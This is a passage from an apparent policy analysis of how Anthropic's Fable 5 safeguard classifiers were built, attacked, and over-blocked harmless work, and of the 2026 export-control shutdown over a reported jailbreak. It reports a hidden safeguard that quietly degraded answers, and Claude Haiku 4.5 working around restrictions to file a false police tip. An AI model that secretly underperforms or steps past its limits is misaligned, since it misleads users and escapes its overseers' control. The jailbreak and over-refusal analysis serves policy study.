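To build a classifier, Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, describing what the classifier should block and allow. A language model uses the rules to generate many examples of harmful and harmless conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifier on these examples. The classifier checks conversations as they happen. When it flags a request to Fable 5, the system passes the request to a weaker model, initially Opus 4.8, and tells the user. API customers get a refusal instead unless they have turned on this hand-over.

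At launch, the new classifiers covered hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). Anthropic sorts hacking-related requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing malware, sabotaging power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a client's defences by attacking them, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known professionals |
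| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests but block a large share |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow, apart from errors |

The classifiers block part of the last two categories because Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin. No classifier can separate harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so the company allows only requests that look clearly safe. Someone who gets past the classifiers with a minor jailbreak may then still obtain only harmless help. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier launch.

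A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that users send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others, so it misses 100 harmful requests and blocks 4,995 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and wrongly blocks 4%, so it misses only 10 harmful requests but blocks 39,960 harmless ones. The wide margin therefore blocks about 390 more harmless requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

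Whether a wide margin is worthwhile depends on how much damage one missed request can do. Flagging many harmless requests might be absurd for Opus 4.7 but reasonable for a model that could help someone attack a hospital's computers. A company can therefore reuse a classifier that it developed on a weak model, but it still has to choose a new margin for the strong one. A wide margin is easier to accept if flagged requests go to another model, because someone whose harmless question triggers the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

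### How well the safeguards performed

#### Resistance to attack

Testers struggled to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Participants in an external reward scheme found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of attempts, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one during brief access. In another test, Fable 5 refused every single-message request from an outside partner for help with planning attacks, writing exploits or avoiding detection, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

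These results suggest that the safeguards improved between April and June, but they don't show why. They also come from Anthropic's own account of tests by organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

#### Harmless requests

Anthropic's early data showed that the safeguards handed over a request in fewer than 5% of sessions, but independent testers found much higher rates on some kinds of work. Most of the testers' figures come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

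| Who measured | What they counted | Share handed over or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users' sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis | Tasks in a general index of ten tests | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Questions on biology and cybersecurity | Nearly 100% |

The figures are compatible because most people don't ask about viruses or software flaws, whereas tests of advanced ability contain many scientific questions. Refusals sharply lowered scores on some of these tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable refused, but at 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The difference implies that Fable refused at least 37.6% of the questions.

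Even a 5% rate of hand-overs can irritate users. If they happened at random, someone with 20 sessions a week would have a 64% chance of having at least one that week. In practice, they were concentrated in a few professions. A biologist may have had them all day while a novelist had none, so the average doesn't show most of the harm.

None of these figures is strictly an error rate. The test questions are harmless, but Anthropic had chosen to block most biology, so the classifiers were often doing what it intended. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes a hand-over that is harder to defend, triggered the day after launch by the question "What is protein?" Fable was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared. Fortune (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as calling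 the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The company had expected such complaints. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at the start (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*), and it planned to narrow the classifiers later.

#### Changes after the launch

The first change to the hacking classifier made it stricter. Outside researchers reported a way past it within days, which led to a US export-control order that took the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

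The biology classifier became much more precise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that biology hand-overs fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results and symptoms to patients. It still handed over questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so it remained unsuitable for professional biological research.

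This is the best-documented improvement to any of the safeguards, though the evidence is incomplete. A classifier can reduce hand-overs simply by blocking less. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and ambiguous research, but didn't report how often it did so before and after the change.

### What came from the practice on Opus 4.7

At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic credited the safeguards to improvements made over "the past few months". That period included the trial on Opus 4.7, but also a lot of other work. The new classifiers extended those the company had used since ASL-3 in 2025. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. By Anthropic's count, the US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours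 attacking the safeguards. The wide safety margin also made a large difference, and the company could have chosen it without any trial.

The trial may have prompted some of this. For example, the doubling of staff would be a corrective action if complaints or successful attacks in April had shown that the safeguards team was too small. But Anthropic has not said that the trial led it to add staff, and the more obvious explanation is that it was about to release a much more dangerous model.

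The trial's most likely contribution was information about harmless requests. Paid attackers can find jailbreaks before a launch, but they do not reproduce the variety of customers' requests. Programmers' debugging questions are much the same for any model, so the classifiers' mistakes on Opus 4.7 would be useful examples for training Fable's classifiers.

Customers did find mistakes. SC Media, summarising reporting by The Register, counted more than 30 complaints in April 2026 on the public page for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The classifiers had flagged prompts in Russian, teaching material on cybersecurity and work on the structure of proteins. Some people with approved exemptions for security work found that the system did not recognise their exemptions through the programming interface. A rehearsal should reveal faults like this last one, because a team that only attacks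 the safeguards might never apply for an exemption. The count is weak evidence of how common the errors were, however, and some complaints concerned a broader classifier than the one for hacking.

Lessons about which requests to allow would have carried over less well. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help find flaws that other available models can find, but not flaws that only Fable could find, so a request that is acceptable for one model can be dangerous for another. Attackers also had more to gain from Fable, so even if the safeguards on Opus 4.7 had held through eight weeks of public use, that would have been weak evidence that they would hold on Fable.

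Two of Fable's safeguards had little or no rehearsal on a weaker model. Safeguards on earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, so Fable's much broader biology classifier was new. Anthropic refined it on Fable after the public release and said that doing so beforehand would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

The other was a safeguard against using Fable to develop rival AI models. It made the model less effective without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published by Interconnects, argued that users could not trust a model that might secretly perform worse for them, and that the measure looked more like protection from competitors than safety. Anthropic gave way the day after the launch and switched to visible hand-overs. In an apology reproduced by Willison (2026), the company explained that users can probe a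 visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, "which takes time to get right". It said an invisible one had let it release Fable quickly.

Critics objected to the secrecy of the unrehearsed safeguard. That secrecy was a policy decision, not a software fault, so the criticism does not show that the safeguard itself failed for lack of rehearsal. A trial on Opus 4.7 would have helped only if users had discovered the hidden safeguard or Anthropic had disclosed it.

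The clearest link between the trial and later practice is the Cyber Verification Program, the exemption scheme for security professionals that Anthropic opened with Opus 4.7. By October 2026 the programme also controlled access to Mythos 5.1, the strongest model, and members of Project Glasswing were joining the programme. Vetting applicants for the weaker model had probably helped prepare staff for this work, because the job had hardly changed.

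The classifiers have continued to change. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, reports that Opus 5 lets all users search source code for flaws, as programmers routinely do with their own work, but still blocks searches of finished programs, which are more useful to attackers. Anthropic has also repeated the paired release, with Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users.

#### The missing results

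Anthropic did not report results from the Opus 4.7 trial in its announcements about Fable's launch, Fable's return in July or the biology update. Outsiders do not know how many requests the classifiers blocked, how many of those were harmless, which kinds of attack succeeded or what the company changed as a result.

Anthropic could have published simple rates for Opus 4.7 without revealing the details of successful attacks, which it had good reason to keep secret. It gave three such figures for Fable: under 5% of sessions, 85% fewer biology hand-overs and over 99% of attempts with the reported technique blocked. It had also promised to report within 90 days on what it learned from Project Glasswing, but set no such deadline for the safeguards trial.

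### The Opus 4.7 trial and the seven tests

The reward scheme that Anthropic ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025 did better against the standards for a useful rehearsal than the public trial did a year later.

| Test | Reward scheme on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | Opus 4.7 trial, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stated objective that can be failed | Passed: a universal jailbreak would show that the classifiers had failed | Mostly failed: Anthropic stated an aim but no result that would count as failure |
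| Real decision-makers present | Partly passed: Anthropic's staff, with no published role for governments | Partly passed, for the same reason |
| An unscripted or hostile element | Passed: outsiders had a financial reason to break the classifiers | Partly passed: anyone could attack, but success was worth less than on Mythos |
| An evaluator who does not run the exercise | Mostly failed: outsiders took part, but Anthropic reported the results | Failed: Anthropic named no outside evaluator for the trial |
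| Published findings | Partly passed: Anthropic reported that testers had found a few possible jailbreaks | Failed: no results published |
| Corrective actions with owners and dates | Partly passed: Anthropic found fixes, but published no owners or dates | Unknown |
| A repeat to see whether the fixes worked | Passed: the scheme continued on Opus 4 | Partly passed: safeguards continued on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, but nobody outside knows which fixes they tested |

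The 2025 scheme did not require a new model, and it gave attackers a reason to report what they found. A public release adds ordinary customers, whose harmless requests show where a classifier is too strict. Before it launched Opus 4.7, Anthropic could have set a target for classifier precision, such as a maximum share of verified security professionals' requests that could be wrongly blocked. If the safeguards had missed the target, Anthropic would have had to choose openly between delaying Fable and releasing it with imprecise safeguards.

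Governments had no announced part in the Opus 4.7 trial. British and American officials helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, which gave them practice in looking for jailbreaks. Anthropic has not described any exercise in which officials practised deciding how to respond to a jailbreak found after launch.

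## How governments and companies responded to real alarms in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using it. Researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it switched the model off for everyone until 1 July.

The Opus 4.7 trial had given Anthropic some practice in running classifiers and vetting applicants for exemptions. But it had not given anyone practice in deciding what to do when an outsider reports a jailbreak in a public model and officials want the model removed the same day, a situation that arose unplanned in June.

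### From launch to shutdown

The government had only begun to write a procedure for releases like this one. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to consult the government before a release, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). But officials had told Anthropic that Fable 5 would be the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). If so, the test came seven weeks before the framework was due.

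Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody had objected. The article is also the main source for what happened next, though its informants were mostly anonymous and had sides to defend.

| US Eastern time | What happened | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
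| Tuesday 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Undisputed |
| Thursday 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials about a jailbreak; at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning | People familiar with the events |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An official |
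| 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but no details | A source at Anthropic |
| 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it did so only after the order. They disagree about whether it had another choice. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had no details to work from. The two sides also dispute whether officials could reach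 Amodei. An official said the company had described him as away at a wellness retreat, while the source said there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Whichever account is right, about a day passed between Amazon's first call and the order. In that time people who had never practised together had to pass on a technical report, judge how serious it was and agree on a remedy.

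### The government's reasons and the objections to them

The Commerce Department did not publish its order. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic considered Fable's hacking abilities too dangerous for general use without safeguards, so the fear was reasonable if the safeguards had failed.

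Jailbreaks of other models had not caused a similar alarm. In April, the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

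Accounts differ on whether the June jailbreak gave anyone access to those abilities. Fox Business reported that it had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening as the order, described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws. The company said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave that task to other models, and all of them could do it, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

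The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, a specialist in reporting software flaws who had read the Amazon report. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers had got the model to do ordinary defensive work, finding flaws and checking that repairs worked. She saw no way to block this without making the model worse for defenders. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she was not an obvious ally of Anthropic, although the company chose to show her the report.

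More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter against the order. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that they argued other models, including Chinese ones, could reproduce the results, and notes that the order did not cover OpenAI's comparable Daybreak model. But according to Moussouris, her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. The letter is good evidence of what security professionals thought about the policy, but weaker evidence about this jailbreak.

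Government testers apparently came to a similar view. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Fable's safeguards from before and after the incident, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers called both versions "extraordinarily strong". The verdict is surprising because the same department had issued the order. But it was Anthropic that made the verdict public, on the day the dispute ended.

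The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, since nobody has published the Amazon report or described what the other five companies told officials. They also made their decision on Friday without the comparisons that Anthropic published on 30 June. Amazon's warning was more credible because Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to harm it.

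The breadth of the order is harder to justify. It covered Mythos 5, which already lacked some of Fable's safeguards, so a way around those safeguards hardly changed the danger from Mythos. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend important software also lost access to it.

Politics may also have affected the decision. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by putting the company on a national security blacklist. Senator Mark Warner, who accepted that some export restrictions on AI might be justified, asked whether security concerns or hostility toward Anthropic had driven this one. No public evidence settles the question. If officials had followed known rules, they could have answered Warner by citing those rules.

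### What was missing

Anthropic and the administration had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak was. Anthropic called this one narrow, while the administration called its source highly credible, which doesn't describe the jailbreak itself. On 26 June, two weeks after the order, CNAS still described the severity as contested.

Anthropic also had no reliable way to check users' nationality while they were using the model. A company can often estimate where a user is, but location doesn't establish nationality. Axios reports that the company was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. But the order also covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

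Anthropic might have kept Fable 5 running for Americans if it had had a nationality check, but it is unclear whether this would have satisfied officials, who had asked for a complete shutdown that afternoon. The first models to return avoided the need for such a check. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to his letter, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Such a list would not work for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

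The most serious gap was the lack of a procedure. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives sent the Commerce Department 12 questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked which tests the order was based on, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem. They also asked what would have to happen before the model could return and who would decide. A department with settled rules could have answered most of these questions on the first day.

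Officials also had few tools. Lutnick relied on a power in a 2018 export law that the department had never used, and export control experts told Reuters that the rules might not apply, because people use AI models remotely and companies do not usually export them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department often sends such private letters to restrict sales of computer chips to China, but had never sent one so broad. It adds that without wider safety rules for AI, the department may have to rely on one-off private orders.

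That left officials with few options between a phone call and a worldwide ban. CNAS lists several intermediate responses, including fixing the particular jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly and limiting access to people who have proved their identity. It proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try them on other companies' models and match the response to the risk. The plan requires no new technology, and a tabletop exercise with an invented jailbreak would probably have shown that such a plan was needed.

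### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates hacking jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four criteria and add up the scores.

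| Criterion | What it measures | What gives a high score | What gives a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts | Nothing that existing tools cannot do |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One technique that works for many | A technique that works for a single flaw |
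| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack | The model does most of the work | Not stated in the text of the draft |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can learn the technique | The technique is public or obvious | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret |

A jailbreak that scores 0 for capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other qualities. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise the level if they think the total is too low for the danger, for example because no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives an example from each end of the range. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and help with a simple database attack that common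 tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

The draft's most useful example concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could. The attacker would have gained something new, so the assessors would go on to the other criteria. If the technique worked only for this flaw, it would score 0 for breadth. But the assessors could still raise the final level, because the draft lists a new, critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

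If somebody uses the same jailbreak on a model today, the model does the same thing as before, but the attacker gains nothing because every scanner can detect Log4Shell. The capability gain is therefore 0, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Under these rules, the June dispute is largely about whether the jailbreak gave users abilities that weaker models lack. If weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, the jailbreak was CJS-0, but if it gave access to the full abilities of Mythos, it would score highly on the first criterion and probably on the second. Testers can check this by giving weaker models the same tasks, and Anthropic had already done some of this by the evening of 12 June. With an agreed scale, officials could have asked for that comparison, or had CAISI make it, before they chose a remedy.

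The scale's criteria are defensible, although they could favor Anthropic. The company drafted the scale just after a dispute in which it had argued that its model added nothing new, and under the scale that argument is enough to reduce any jailbreak to the lowest level. But Amazon, which had raised the alarm, is helping to draft the scale, and CNAS had independently proposed a similar list of criteria a few days earlier. The CNAS list also includes depth, meaning whether a jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long task that the model carries out alone.

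Because the scale always compares jailbreaks with existing tools, it may later mislead officials. A jailbreak's level falls when other tools catch up, even if an attacker could do as much damage with it as before. If somebody published the weights of a model with the abilities of Mythos, many jailbreaks of Fable 5 would drop to CJS-0. Blocking them would achieve little by then, but officials who watched only the scale would see the levels fall while the danger to the public rose.

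Software security has had a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, for about two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) warns that organisations used its scores to decide which flaws to repair first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer did. The US government has since stopped basing its repair deadlines on them. A jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and a jailbreak of a model that controls a company's servers could also get the same score. The newsletter also questions whether people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates, and argues for an independent body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. This concern is fair, even though the newsletter's author helped found OWASP's rival scale for AI.

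### What else changed after June

Anthropic announced several other measures on 30 June. Some deal with the faults that June had exposed, but others would have made little difference.

| Measure | Would it have helped on 12 June? |
|---|---|
| A team that watches the main channels for reporting jailbreaks around the clock | Perhaps, if Amazon had used such a channel before it called the government |
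| Immediate first fixes for the most severe jailbreaks | Only if Anthropic had agreed that this one was severe |
| Prompt notice to the government of serious jailbreaks and misuse | Probably not, since the government already knew |
| Earlier government access to new models and their safeguards | Probably not much, since officials had already tested Fable 5 |
| Anthropic staff who work beside government testers | Perhaps, because each side would have known whom to call |

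The promise of earlier testing mainly extends testing that had already happened. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before the launch. The failure came after the launch, when new information arrived and nobody had agreed how to handle it. Anthropic's list of commitments does not include an exercise to practise the new arrangements. It also does not include a way to check nationality, so another order in the same terms could have the same effect.

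The new reporting channel is a clear improvement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that anyone can use it to report a hacking jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a secrecy agreement. Researchers may tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. But the channel pays nothing and covers only hacking. Someone who finds a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons still has to join a closed programme and needs Anthropic's consent to discuss the result, even after the company has fixed the problem.

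Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since biological weapons are hardly a smaller danger than hacking. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and both want outsiders to have a larger role. But their explanation fits the dates, because the open channel appeared only after the government had shut down Fable 5 over a hacking jailbreak. Companies that had not had a model shut down changed less. In August, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a universal jailbreak with evidence that the model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

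Lutnick lifted the controls in a letter of 30 June but reserved the right to restore them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter applies only to Anthropic. It does not define a breach, and it gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

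Officials began to intervene earlier. By mid-July, according to the law firm Spencer Fane, OpenAI had, at the government's request, released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. Holding back a model is easier than recalling one that customers already depend on. But Spencer Fane argues that the voluntary system had become coercive in practice, because such a request is hard to refuse when the government has just shut down a competitor's product.

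More formal steps began on 29 September, when several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

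Unlike the June promises, these steps have deadlines and apply to six companies. An auditor could also check whether a company monitors its reporting channels at night. But audits and internal controls do not settle who decides how to respond, and on what evidence, when someone reports a jailbreak in a model that is already public.

### Were later responses better?

Three later alarms give some idea of whether people had learned from June, although none of them repeated it.

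| Alarm | Who found the problem | What happened before the public knew | Who could end the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 jailbreak, June | Amazon researchers | Companies warned the government | Anthropic, by switching off the model |
| False tip to police, July | Anthropic | About two months passed before it detected and reported the tip | Anthropic, by cutting its tests off from the internet |
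| PHP flaws, October | Security researchers using AI | Word leaked before the fixes were ready | Every website operator separately |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December | Anthropic and OpenAI | The companies told the government | Everyone who uses the affected algorithms |

#### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026; The Business Times, *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites*, October 2026).

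The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). In most cases the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This happened within weeks of Anthropic's promises to watch for trouble around the clock and inform the government quickly, but it would be unfair to say the company broke them. The new team watches for outside reports of people misusing Fable 5, and this case involved no misuse by a user and no outside report. Anthropic's promise to notify the government covered its federal counterparts, which do not include a city police department.

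The June jailbreak therefore explains what Anthropic was watching, but not why it took so long to notice the Philadelphia case. To notice it sooner, the company would have needed to monitor its own models' actions during testing, and the jailbreak had given it no particular reason to improve that monitoring. The Philadelphia case supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view that companies repair the part of the system that has just caused them trouble. But it is one case, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company would have taken even longer a year earlier.

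Once Anthropic knew, it took a stronger step than any it had taken on the process in June. It suspended internet access, which stops the same thing from happening in any internal evaluation, whatever the model does. The decision was also easy, because it inconvenienced the company's own researchers but lost it no customers.

#### The PHP emergency

On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before sites were repaired. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access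 to their sites. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

The June dispute over Fable 5 had little to do with how this went. PHP's developers and the operators of a vast number of websites had to act, and hardly any of them had taken part in that dispute. They were also repairing ordinary software, for which the security profession has had procedures for decades. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount that since 1988 a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute has received reports of flaws, told the affected companies and arranged a period of secrecy while they prepare repairs.

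The leak shows that even a mature procedure can break down when someone discloses confidential information. It also shows why the jailbreak scale includes discoverability. A flaw known only to a few trusted people becomes far more urgent when others learn of it, even if the flaw itself hasn't changed. A company that rates a confidential jailbreak as moderate should therefore have its response ready before the technique becomes public.

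The lesson from June that a release can be withdrawn within hours might mislead people here. Anthropic removed Fable 5 from use less than five hours after the order arrived because the model ran on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody could have done the same for PHP, since each operator has to install the fix. The sites that temporarily restricted some access did by choice, on a small scale, what Anthropic had done for everyone. An AI model with published weights would be more like PHP than like Fable 5, but worse, because a user who wants to misuse the model has no reason to install a fix.

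#### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

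This was much more orderly than June. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up the same switch. The United States had told Britain's cybersecurity agency about the discovery, and the agency confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The public got one broadly consistent account, whereas in June it had got rival versions from anonymous sources.

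The events of June may well have contributed. Anthropic had promised to share information with the government quickly, and its staff had spent more than two weeks in regular meetings with officials, so by December they probably knew whom to call. Both companies had also seen how damaging it was when the government heard of a danger from someone else.

But there are other explanations. Security researchers have long told the people who can fix a problem before telling everyone else, and Anthropic had already done this in April, when it offered Mythos Preview to the maintainers of important software before the public. The December problem was also easier to handle. The companies had made the discovery themselves and only they could describe it, so they had no accuser to dispute. They also had no public model to recall. OpenAI behaved as Anthropic did, although the June order had not applied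 to it. It could have learned by watching, but its conduct fits the established custom equally well.

Because of the secrecy, people could not tell which algorithms were weak or whether their own systems were at risk. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in price. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (December 2026) passed on a report that one standard used in online finance was safe. A severity scale for such weaknesses might have let the companies say more without revealing their methods, but Anthropic's draft scale covers only jailbreaks.

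The companies and the government may also disagree about what should happen next. The NSA asked both companies to pause their research on cryptography and leave further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026). The joint statement announced new safeguards and tighter access to the findings, but no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026).

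In June, officials had also started with a request. When Anthropic did not comply, they issued an order within hours. The known steps under the September accord do not cover what should happen if a company declines a request like the NSA's.

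## Simulated AI emergencies as an alternative to real releases

Officials and AI companies could practise handling a refused request like the NSA's in an afternoon tabletop exercise, which needs no model and puts no users at risk. Several organisations have held exercises about AI since 2020, and some of the faults they found resemble those behind the US government's suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026. There is much less evidence that the exercises led to changes. CISA's exercises led to a published playbook, and the government AI institutes applied the lessons of each joint test to the next. No follow-up to the other exercises appears to have been published.

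### CISA's exercises and the playbook

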